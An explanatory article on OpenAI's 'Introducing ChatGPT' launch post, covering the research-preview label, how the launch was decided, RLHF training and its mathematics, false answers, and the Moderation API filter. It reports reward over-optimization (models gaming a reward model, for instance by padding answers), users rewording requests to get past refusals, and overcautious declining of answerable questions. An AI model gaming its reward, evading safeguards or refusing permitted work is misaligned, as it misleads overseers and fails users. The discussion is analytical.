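# OpenAI's "Introducing ChatGPT" post and its research-preview framing

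## What the post said and why OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released it to the public on 30 November 2022. The announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022), offered the chatbot for free as a "research preview", OpenAI's label for a public release that it presents as unfinished and hopes to get feedback on. The term has no fixed legal or technical definition.

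OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Yao (2023), in *The Story Behind ChatGPT*, traces it to a 2015 meeting where Elon Musk and Sam Altman discussed a lab that would share its work with anyone. By 2022 it had a profit-making arm, with Altman as chief executive, and its best-known work was on large language models. These programs learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and they write by repeating the prediction. OpenAI released one called GPT-3 in 2020 and a descendant trained on computer code, Codex, in 2021. Both reached mainly software developers, who paid to call the models from their own programs through an application programming interface, or API.

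GPT-3 continues the text it receives and does not necessarily follow instructions in it. In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a set of models trained from GPT-3 to follow written instructions. These were also for developers. Heaven (2023) notes in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that OpenAI had not pitched any of its earlier language models to the general public. ChatGPT was closely related to InstructGPT but built on a newer base model, GPT-3.5, and anyone could use it from a web page.

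### The post, part by part

The post opens by claiming that ChatGPT's dialogue format lets it answer follow-up questions, admit errors, dispute false premises and refuse improper requests. OpenAI (2022) then says it released ChatGPT to "get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses".

The post then shows a sample conversation in which a user pastes in part of a program written in the language Go and complains that an error never surfaces. ChatGPT asks for more context, gets a little, and then suggests that the problem may be a channel (Go's way of passing values between parts of a program) that never closes. This is an odd example to showcase, because the diagnosis is wrong. The second statement in the user's code already schedules that channel to close. The sample is also meant to show the model asking clarifying questions, which the post later says it seldom does.

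The methods section explains in two paragraphs and a diagram that OpenAI trained the model on conversations written by people and then on people's rankings of its answers. The post then lists five limitations, the first of which is that ChatGPT sometimes writes plausible but false answers. Next, it describes the release as part of OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment", under which the company releases successively more capable systems and learns from their use. It says training on human feedback led to "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but gives no figures.

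The post compares InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's responses to a prompt about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then described the visit as explicitly imaginary. The contrast is real and easy to grasp, but it comes from a single prompt that OpenAI chose.

In the last part of the post, OpenAI asks users to report bad outputs and mentions a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. It closes by promising to apply the lessons of this release to "the deployment of more capable systems".

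### What the label promised

The phrase "research preview" became closely tied to the launch, but it appears only once in the post, where OpenAI says use is free during the preview. Further down, OpenAI calls the launch a "research release". Altman used the same term on Twitter that day, in a thread that Willison (2025) reproduces, and described ChatGPT as "an early demo of what's possible" with many limitations.

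The post committed OpenAI to little. It said that ChatGPT would be free for the time being, that OpenAI wanted feedback from users, and that the model had known faults. It set no end date for the preview and no test that ChatGPT had to pass first. It put no limit on the number of users, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported at the time that an OpenAI account was enough. The post included no safety evaluation, although John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led the case for launching, later told Heaven that the company had run some "limited evaluations" beforehand and found the model somewhat more factual and safer than others.

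OpenAI had also used the label "research preview" in spring 2022 for DALL·E 2, a system that makes images from written descriptions. Unlike ChatGPT, DALL·E 2 had a waiting list, from which OpenAI gradually let people in. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026) that a request to skip that list led to a job interview at the company. The DALL·E 2 preview ended in July 2022, when OpenAI moved the system to a "beta" with paid credits. ChatGPT's preview had no such clear end.

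OpenAI chose the label partly out of modesty about the technology. Liam Fedus, a researcher on the project, told Heaven that the team "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". That was a fair description of the model, since Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team (which worked on making AI do what users want), said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed little difference in raw ability, and that ChatGPT was simply easier to use. The label also lowered expectations of service. In a company podcast (OpenAI, 2025), Turley said the message to users had been "No guarantees. Maybe it goes down".

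OpenAI has edited the page since it was first published. The original title, according to a forum's copy of OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, was "ChatGPT: Optimizing Language Models for Dialogue", which reads like the title of a technical report. By April 2023 the title was "Introducing ChatGPT", the page was listed under "Product" and "Announcements", and a link to a paid subscription appeared above the sentence about free use. OpenAI later changed the address in that sentence from chat.openai.com to chatgpt.com. By August 2026 OpenAI had added a note at the top that ChatGPT "has evolved substantially since then", but the sentence about the free research preview remained, still in the present tense.

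### How OpenAI decided to launch

People who were at OpenAI then remember the decision somewhat differently. In a passage Willison quotes, Forbes reported in February 2023 that Altman and colleagues shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields, then returned to it in November after those tools didn't catch on among staff. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), based on interviews with four members of the team, describes a debate over whether to build a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, in which Schulman argued for a general one.

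OpenAI had decent reasons to wait. GPT-4, a much stronger model, was already in development. Meta had just withdrawn a bot called Galactica after it produced false research. OpenAI had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year, to almost no interest. A trial of ChatGPT with about 50 friends and relatives had mixed results. Fedus recalled that roughly a tenth used it every day, though two of them, both company founders, used it for 12 to 16 hours at a stretch. But Schulman and Altman wanted to get the system to users early, and with two weeks of November left, Schulman chose the last day of the month.

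Competition was also a factor, though it is hard to say how much it mattered. The Verge cites New York Times reporting that some staff feared rivals would release their chatbots first. A November 2025 Atlantic article, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, said that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market and that the company told staff not to frame the release as a product launch. In their own recollections, team members focus on feedback and the approaching holidays.

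Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on the company podcast that the night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. According to Chen, the question "Do we actually launch this thing?" was still open. Chen and Turley now conclude that people inside a lab are poor judges of what outsiders will find useful. They may well be right, but both were speaking as executives of a product with hundreds of millions of users, and Sutskever's test could as easily have been a reason to hold off.

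Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that testers had found unwanted outputs, but that GPT-3.5 produced the same ones and was already public. "So in terms of risk, as a research preview", she said, "it felt fine". Schulman's standard was somewhat stricter but still relative, since ChatGPT had to be better on factuality and safety than the language models already available. Both judgements concern the model and take little account of how many people would use it, or how different they would be from developers with API keys, though this would hardly have mattered if ChatGPT had stayed a small preview.

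Almost nobody at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to grow much, and employees' typical guesses about its user numbers were far too low. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote about this in The Atlantic in November 2023, drawing on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press. In the passage that Willison (2023) quotes, one employee describes a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, with a top guess of 100,000. The Verge describes a poll on the company's internal chat in which most answers fell between 10,000 and 50,000 and colleagues called one suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. The two accounts may describe the same contest or separate ones.

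The Atlantic also reports that many employees not directly involved, "including those in safety functions", did not realise that the launch had happened. This seems to conflict with Leike's statement to Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model" before release. Both could be true if people tested the model without knowing when, or whether, it would be released. The two accounts suggest that OpenAI considered the launch too minor to announce widely even to its own staff. "Low-key research preview" became an office joke, and employees had it printed on laptop stickers.

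### What the board knew

OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose job was to oversee the company, appears to have had no formal notice either. Fortune (2024) reported that Helen Toner, a director at the time, said on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, said the launch was one example of him withholding information from directors.

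Bret Taylor, who had since become chair of the board, replied for OpenAI. He said that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal and concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about "product safety or security, the pace of development", finances or statements to investors. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, observed that Taylor had not rebutted anything Toner said.

The matter came up again under oath in 2026, at the California trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. On 6 May the court played a video deposition in which Toner repeated the account (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Toner found out from screenshots and was not surprised, because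 she was used to the board being told little. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about a release on that scale without any communication, and that this was the first concern about Altman she raised internally.

Toner's and Zilis's accounts agree, though neither witness was neutral. Toner had helped to remove Altman, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with Musk, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). By "the board" they must mean the outside directors, because Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also held seats and plainly knew. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned the company's turn towards profit, so the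 verdict did not settle whether directors should have heard about ChatGPT.

OpenAI's managers may not have told the board about ChatGPT because they considered it only a demo. Turley told BG2Pod that OpenAI meant it as one and planned "to wind it down after a month". If managers believed that, their silence was more a misjudgment of what ChatGPT would become than an attempt to hide it. But this explanation also reflects badly on OpenAI, since it means that a modest label was enough for a public release to bypass the board.

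### From preview to product

The forecast proved wrong within days. Users in Japan overloaded the site hours after launch, while the researchers in San Francisco slept. Turley recalled that he suspected the dashboard was broken on the first day, and by the fourth accepted that ChatGPT would "change the world". ChatGPT passed a million users in five days.

User figures for the next two months are well known but not very firm. Analysts at the investment bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which led to the claim that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer application in history. The Verge puts the total two months after launch at more than 30 million. OpenAI reports weekly users, a stricter measure. That count reached 100 million only in November 2023 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026, according to a list in 凤凰网's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article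 on a Chinese news site. By either two-month figure, the preview had hundreds of times as many users as OpenAI's staff had guessed.

OpenAI did not wind the preview down. It ran short of processors and database connections, and for weeks the site often turned visitors away. On 1 February 2023 the company announced ChatGPT Plus, a subscription at $20 a month, and kept a free version. Turley told BG2Pod that a product cannot disappear whenever it reaches capacity, and that charging was a way to shape demand. By March, Agarwal was telling Heaven that "ChatGPT is a product now", while Leike, in the same article, wanted OpenAI to make clear that it was "not a finished product". Both were right, so the "research preview" label no longer did much to distinguish ChatGPT from a product. The post never recorded an end to the preview, and the launch of the paid plan is the closest thing to one.

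OpenAI later used the "research preview" label for paid products. In January 2025 it released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, as a research preview for US subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, a large general-purpose model, under the same label, again starting with Pro subscribers. Rivals also adopted the phrase. In January 2026 Anthropic introduced Cowork, an agent for office tasks, as a research preview for customers on its most expensive individual plan.

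## How ChatGPT was trained and why its admitted faults followed

Most of the faults OpenAI admitted in its launch post follow from how it trained the model. The base model, GPT-3.5, finished its initial training in early 2022. To turn it into a chatbot, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model so that its answers get high scores from a second model trained to predict what people prefer.

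### The three training steps

The first step was supervised fine-tuning, further training on example answers that people have written. OpenAI had people it called AI trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they could draw on suggestions from a model. OpenAI then converted its InstructGPT data to dialogue and mixed it with these conversations.

Next, OpenAI built the reward model, which predicts people's preferences. OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and generated several alternatives. Trainers ranked the versions from best to worst, and the reward model learned from the rankings.

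In the last step, the chatbot wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) made high-scoring replies more likely. PPO limits the size of each update so one batch of scores cannot change the model too much. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already described the same sequence of human comparisons, reward model and PPO, applied to summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI's post says that ChatGPT's training differed only slightly from InstructGPT's, in how OpenAI collected the data. For InstructGPT, contractors answered separate requests and ranked alternative answers. The requests came from the contractors themselves or from OpenAI's API customers, and only about 8% of the customers' requests were chat. For ChatGPT, trainers wrote both sides of a conversation, with a model's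 suggestions available to them, and ranked alternatives for a single message within a longer exchange.

### The mathematics

The post contains no formulas, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the ones for InstructGPT. They trained the reward model to make this loss small for each pair of ranked answers:

$$\ell = -\ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)$$

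Here $x$ is a request, $y_1$ is the answer a labeller preferred, $y_2$ is the one ranked lower, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Each labeller ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The full loss is the average over all pairs and requests.

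Suppose the reward model scores one reply 2.0 and another 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a labeller will prefer the first reply. If the labeller does, the loss is $-\ln 0.82$, or about 0.20. If the labeller prefers the other reply, the loss is about 1.70, and training pushes the scores much harder, in the opposite direction. The loss depends on the difference between the scores, and the formula has no term for whether either reply is true.

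The last training step maximises a second expression:

$$E_{(x,y)}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

The fraction compares how likely the reply is under the model in training ($\pi^{\text{RL}}$) with how likely it was under the supervised model ($\pi^{\text{SFT}}$). The more training has raised a reply's probability, the more the expression subtracts from its score. The final term mixes in ordinary text from GPT-3's original training. Without this term, the model got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French.

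Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. If the reply that scored 2.0 is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and training has made each token 10% more likely, the logarithm of the fraction is $100 \times \ln 1.1$, or about 9.5. The penalty is then $0.02 \times 9.5$, or about 0.19, which leaves a reward of 1.81. The penalty would cancel this reply's lead of 1.5 over the other one only if each token became about 2.1 times as likely. A penalty of this size discourages drift but still allows large changes to the model that raise its score.

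### What the InstructGPT tests found

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model predicted the preferred answer about 72% of the time for contractors whose comparisons it was trained on and 70% for others.

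Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results from labellers who had produced none of the training data. The full-size model's RLHF run used less than 2% of the computation that went into GPT-3.

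The results on truthfulness were good but more mixed. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the paper's introduction says InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But the results section calls the improvements "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

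InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request it had no advantage, and when researchers asked for toxic text it produced much more than GPT-3 did. It showed no clear improvement on two tests of social bias.

The ChatGPT post gave no such figures, so the InstructGPT results are the closest substitute. They are good evidence that the method worked in early 2022, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT itself was wrong at launch.

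### False answers

OpenAI gave three reasons why plausible but false answers were hard to fix. The simplest is that reinforcement learning had no source of truth. The reward model predicts what a labeller will like, so a false answer that convinces labellers scores as high as a true one. OpenAI made this worse for InstructGPT by telling labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they produced training data. It reversed that order for the final evaluations. The ChatGPT post doesn't describe the instructions OpenAI gave ChatGPT's trainers.

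OpenAI also wrote that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives later figures that bear on this trade-off, from a test of short factual questions called SimpleQA:

| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

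The more cautious model's share of correct answers was two percentage points lower, and its share of wrong answers was 49 points lower. That is a much better trade-off than the 2022 post implies. However, the two models differ in more than caution, and SimpleQA is hard enough that a model that declines a question would seldom have answered it correctly. Declining as often on easier questions would be more annoying.

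The remaining reason is that the ideal answer, in OpenAI's words, "depends on what the model knows", whereas the examples reflect what the trainer knows. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes this argument in detail. Suppose a trainer who knows a scientist's birthplace writes a confident answer, but the model has no record of that birthplace. By copying the example, the model learns to answer such questions confidently even when it has to guess. Conversely, if the trainer writes "I don't know" in response to a question the model could answer, the model can learn to withhold such answers.

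In principle, reinforcement learning should correct this by giving a consistently overconfident model less reward, but only if the reward depends on being right. A reward model built on human preference may instead reward sounding right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, reprints a chart showing that before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. The paper contrasts this with models after such training, whose confidence may no longer match their accuracy.

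Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to the initial training on text, an earlier stage than the 2022 post traced them to. They prove that, under certain conditions, including that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, its rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so no model can tell true claims about them from false ones unless those facts appear often enough in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

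Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining to answer, so a guess could only help a model's score. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is, for example, more than 90% confident, then giving one point for a correct answer and deducting nine for a mistake. Guessing would then raise the score on average only when the model's confidence is above 90%. This account fits recent models, which developers tune with benchmark scores in mind, better than the ChatGPT of 2022, whose last training step rewarded answers that people preferred.

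False answers have become much rarer but still occur. In 2025 OpenAI tested models on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing and found at least one major incorrect claim in 20.6% of responses from GPT-4o and 4.8% from GPT-5's reasoning version. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) reports 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on three sets of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another substantial drop in errors, on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes.

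### Sensitivity to phrasing

OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might claim not to know something and then answer correctly after a slight rephrasing, and that repeating the same prompt could also change the answer. OpenAI didn't explain why, but the cause may be how language models generate text. A model assigns probabilities to possible replies and then draws from them. Nearly all the probability falls on one answer when the model has learned a fact well, but otherwise it spreads over several, perhaps including "I don't know", and a small change of wording or another draw can produce a different one. Fine-tuning on a trainer's knowledge adds to the problem, because the examples teach the model to admit ignorance when the trainer would, whether or not the model has learned the answer.

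This fault is therefore closely related to false answers. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. In ten trials, it also counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. A newer DeepSeek reasoning model, which spells the word out before answering, counted letters reliably. The fall in factual errors since then should have made contradictory answers rarer too, though error rates don't measure consistency directly.

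### Long answers and over-optimization

ChatGPT at launch was often wordy and kept repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. In the post, OpenAI attributed these faults to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to over-optimization, which means training a model so hard to raise its reward-model score that its answers get worse by human judgement.

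Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a month before ChatGPT came out. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements of about 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

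For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The distance $d$ is the square root of the average drift from the starting model, measured with the same log ratio as in the InstructGPT penalty. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and this $\beta$ is not the $\beta$ in the penalty. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the slope is zero. Under the formula, the score falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance, erasing the gain from training.

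Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. In these experiments, the drift penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to explain why the gold score falls. If the longer answers in the rankings are usually the better ones, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. The language model then writes answers far longer than any the labellers ranked, and these still score highly even though the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, where models wrote very long answers to requests that called for short ones. InstructGPT's example answers were brief, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors'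 own requests and 88 for customers', so the excessive length probably came from the rankings rather than from imitating the examples.

Over-optimization and the trainers' preference for long answers need different remedies. Gao and colleagues calculate that training in several rounds, with fresh rankings each time, should reduce over-optimization, and OpenAI did train ChatGPT in several rounds. But if trainers favour long answers, each new round of rankings will repeat that preference. The gold-model experiment does not cover this problem, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

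Later work suggests that over-optimization is hard to avoid by changing the algorithm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model and finds the same rise and fall. Correcting for length in training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the result of Gao and colleagues as its closest experimental precedent, but notes that they found no explicit law for how the effect changes with the amount of preference data.

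ChatGPT's answers have become shorter. Tom's Guide's *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant* cites OpenAI's figure of roughly 30% fewer words in certain scenarios, and the reviewer had the same impression. But the bias towards length persists in automated grading. OpenAI's health benchmarks can reward longer answers, so in 2026 OpenAI adjusted the scores for length. On its test for clinicians' questions, it deducted 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000.

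### Guessing at unclear requests

OpenAI said that ChatGPT would ideally ask what an ambiguous question meant, but that it usually guessed. The post doesn't explain why. One likely cause is that a single trainer wrote both sides of each conversation. A trainer who wrote the user's question already knows what it means and has little reason to ask. A model that copies these conversations will ask about as rarely as the trainer did, even though it knows much less about what the user meant.

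The InstructGPT data would have added to the habit of guessing instead of asking. Its labellers had to infer what unclear requests meant and skip the very unclear ones, which removed many of the cases where asking would have been the right response. The reinforcement learning step also scored each request and reply as a complete exchange, so a clarifying question could earn credit for itself but not for the better answer it might have led to. Many benchmarks similarly give no credit for requesting clarification, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

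By 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models said that asking for clarification or admitting uncertainty was better than confidently giving information that might be wrong. Some of the concern has since shifted to models that ask too many questions. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* reports that OpenAI presented GPT-5.5 Instant as asking fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. That would be an improvement, but a model could ask fewer unnecessary questions and still fail to ask when a request is ambiguous.

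The last limitation listed in the post is that ChatGPT sometimes followed harmful instructions or showed bias. This has a similar origin, since helpfulness also took priority over harmlessness in InstructGPT's training labels.

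## The safeguards and the feedback channels at launch

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests and ran a separate filter, the Moderation API, alongside it. It admitted that ChatGPT would still sometimes follow such requests. It expected both safeguards to make mistakes and asked users to report them.

### From request to refusal

If ChatGPT refused a user's request in December 2022 for a letter threatening to hurt a neighbour, it did so because reinforcement learning from human feedback had made a refusal more likely than the letter. The model did not check the request against a list of banned topics. Refusals learned through this training can extend to requests that no trainer thought of, but they are probabilistic, so rewording a request can change the outcome, and users soon got past them.

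The Moderation API was a classifier that worked outside the model and estimated how likely a text was to be violent, sexual or otherwise unwanted. When it flagged something, the ChatGPT page could show a warning or block the text. The filter might therefore have blocked the letter even if the model had agreed to write it, and it might also have blocked the same letter for a novelist who wanted it for a villain. OpenAI said it expected "some false negatives and positives for now", meaning that the filter would miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text.

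### How OpenAI built the filter

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind the Moderation API. The classifier scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and separately for three severe kinds: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. OpenAI started from a small GPT model and replaced its last layer with eight small networks, one for each score.

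The main difficulty was finding harmful text to train the classifier on. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so people labelling random text would spend nearly all their time on harmless material. OpenAI instead used active learning, in which the classifier's scores help determine which texts people label. The current version scored a large random sample of real traffic, with personal details masked. People then labelled a mixture of random texts, high-scoring texts, and texts scoring near 0.5, where its predictions were least certain. OpenAI retrained the classifier on the newly labelled texts and repeated the process. In one experiment, about 40% of the texts chosen this way were undesired in some respect, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. OpenAI also had GPT-3 write examples for the rarest categories.

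Early versions of the classifier labeled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. OpenAI added 69,000 artificial examples that attached the same insults to groups of people and to harmless objects such as blankets, to teach it that neither an insult nor the name of a group is hateful by itself. This reduced the bias, but Markov and colleagues say they could not remove it entirely.

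OpenAI measured the classifier by precision, the share of flagged texts that are undesired, and recall, the share of undesired texts that it flags. Lowering the score needed for a flag raises recall but usually reduces precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes performance at every setting, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On public test data, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.97 for sexual content, 0.81 for self-harm, 0.80 for hate, 0.74 for violence and 0.62 for harassment. It beat Perspective, an established comment-moderation tool, in the four categories where the two were roughly comparable. However, that test used OpenAI's own definitions, and Perspective did better on most measures in a test built around toxic comments. In experiments on OpenAI's real traffic, the best self-harm score was only about 0.63.

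Two gaps in the classifier mattered more for a public chatbot than they had for OpenAI's earlier customers, who were developers. Only about 5% of the training texts were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested the classifier on them, yet users in Japan overloaded ChatGPT on its first night. The classifier also had no category for false statements or dangerous medical advice, so a calm, polite but wrong answer about a drug dose would have passed.

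### Missed harms and wrongful blocks

An example shows why OpenAI had to expect both to miss harmful messages and to flag harmless ones. Suppose 400 of a million messages involve self-harm, the 0.04% rate that Markov and colleagues observed. Using invented error rates, a high threshold catches half of the 400 and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless messages, a medium one catches 80% and flags 0.1%, and a low one catches 95% and flags 1%.

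| Threshold for flagging | Caught | Missed | Harmless but flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Medium | 320 | 80 | 1,000 | 24% |
| Low | 380 | 20 | 10,000 | 4% |

The medium filter leaves 99.9% of harmless messages unflagged, but about three-quarters of its flags are still wrong because harmless messages are so much more common than harmful ones. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one adds 7.5 wrongful flags for each extra harmful message caught, and moving from medium to low adds 150. Whether the extra catches justify the wrongful flags depends on what a flag does. If it shows a warning with a helpline number, a wrongly flagged user is only briefly annoyed, so a low threshold is reasonable. Blocking is much harder to defend at that threshold, since it would stop another 9,000 harmless messages to catch 60 more harmful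 ones. OpenAI's post gave no thresholds or error rates, so users could not tell how it had balanced wrongful flags against missed harmful messages.

### The people who labelled the text

The filter depended on people reading the material it was meant to catch. Perrigo's (2023) TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to the outsourcing firm Sama in November 2021. Some described child sexual abuse, torture, murder or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled the passages, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work.

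All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions. Sama disputed much of the account. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama put the number at 70. Sama said pay after tax ran from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. It also said licensed therapists were available at any time, but workers called the counselling rare and unhelpful. Perrigo had seen payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents, so the reported pay is better supported than the claims about workload or the quality of the counselling.

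OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had contributed to a detection tool it eventually built into ChatGPT, and called such classification "a necessary step" in limiting violent and sexual content. It said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could decline any task without penalty, which leaves open whether it checked.

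Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It said it did so because OpenAI had asked for images in some illegal categories during a separate pilot project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Several workers said managers told them the reason was TIME's recent exposé of Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

Markov and colleagues, who mention only "external annotators", stress that good labels need precise instructions and regular sessions to settle unclear cases. The documents Perrigo saw include a Sama worker's question to OpenAI's researchers about how to label a story with ambiguous consent, but no reply.

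### The Columbus comparison

In the post, OpenAI supported its claim to have reduced harmful and untruthful outputs with two replies about Columbus arriving in 2015. They show that ChatGPT could catch a false premise that InstructGPT had accepted, but not how often it would do so. If ChatGPT had corrected only one false premise in five, someone who tried ten such questions would still have had an 89% chance of getting at least one good reply to publish. There is no sign that OpenAI searched in this way, but a reader could not have told from the post whether it had.

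The comparison also can't show that reinforcement learning from human feedback caused the reductions, as OpenAI said, because InstructGPT had that training too. A difference between the two models must come from something else, such as the newer base model or the dialogue data. The example doesn't involve harm either, and InstructGPT's cheerful answer is defensible if the user wanted a story.

ChatGPT's answer is better, but it includes the mistaken claim that Columbus would probably be shocked to learn that people already lived in the land he "discovered". He met them in 1492, and a few lines later the same reply mentions the charge that he enslaved and killed them. A fair test would run both models several times on each of a large set of prompts chosen in advance, and have people grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI had done something close to this for InstructGPT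 earlier in the year.

### Ratings, reports and a contest

Users could rate replies in the ChatGPT interface, explain what was wrong with them, and report mistakes by the filter. OpenAI was most interested in harm that might occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", when nobody is trying to trick the model. That was a sensible priority because someone who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad, whereas people who defeat a safeguard tend to publicise it.

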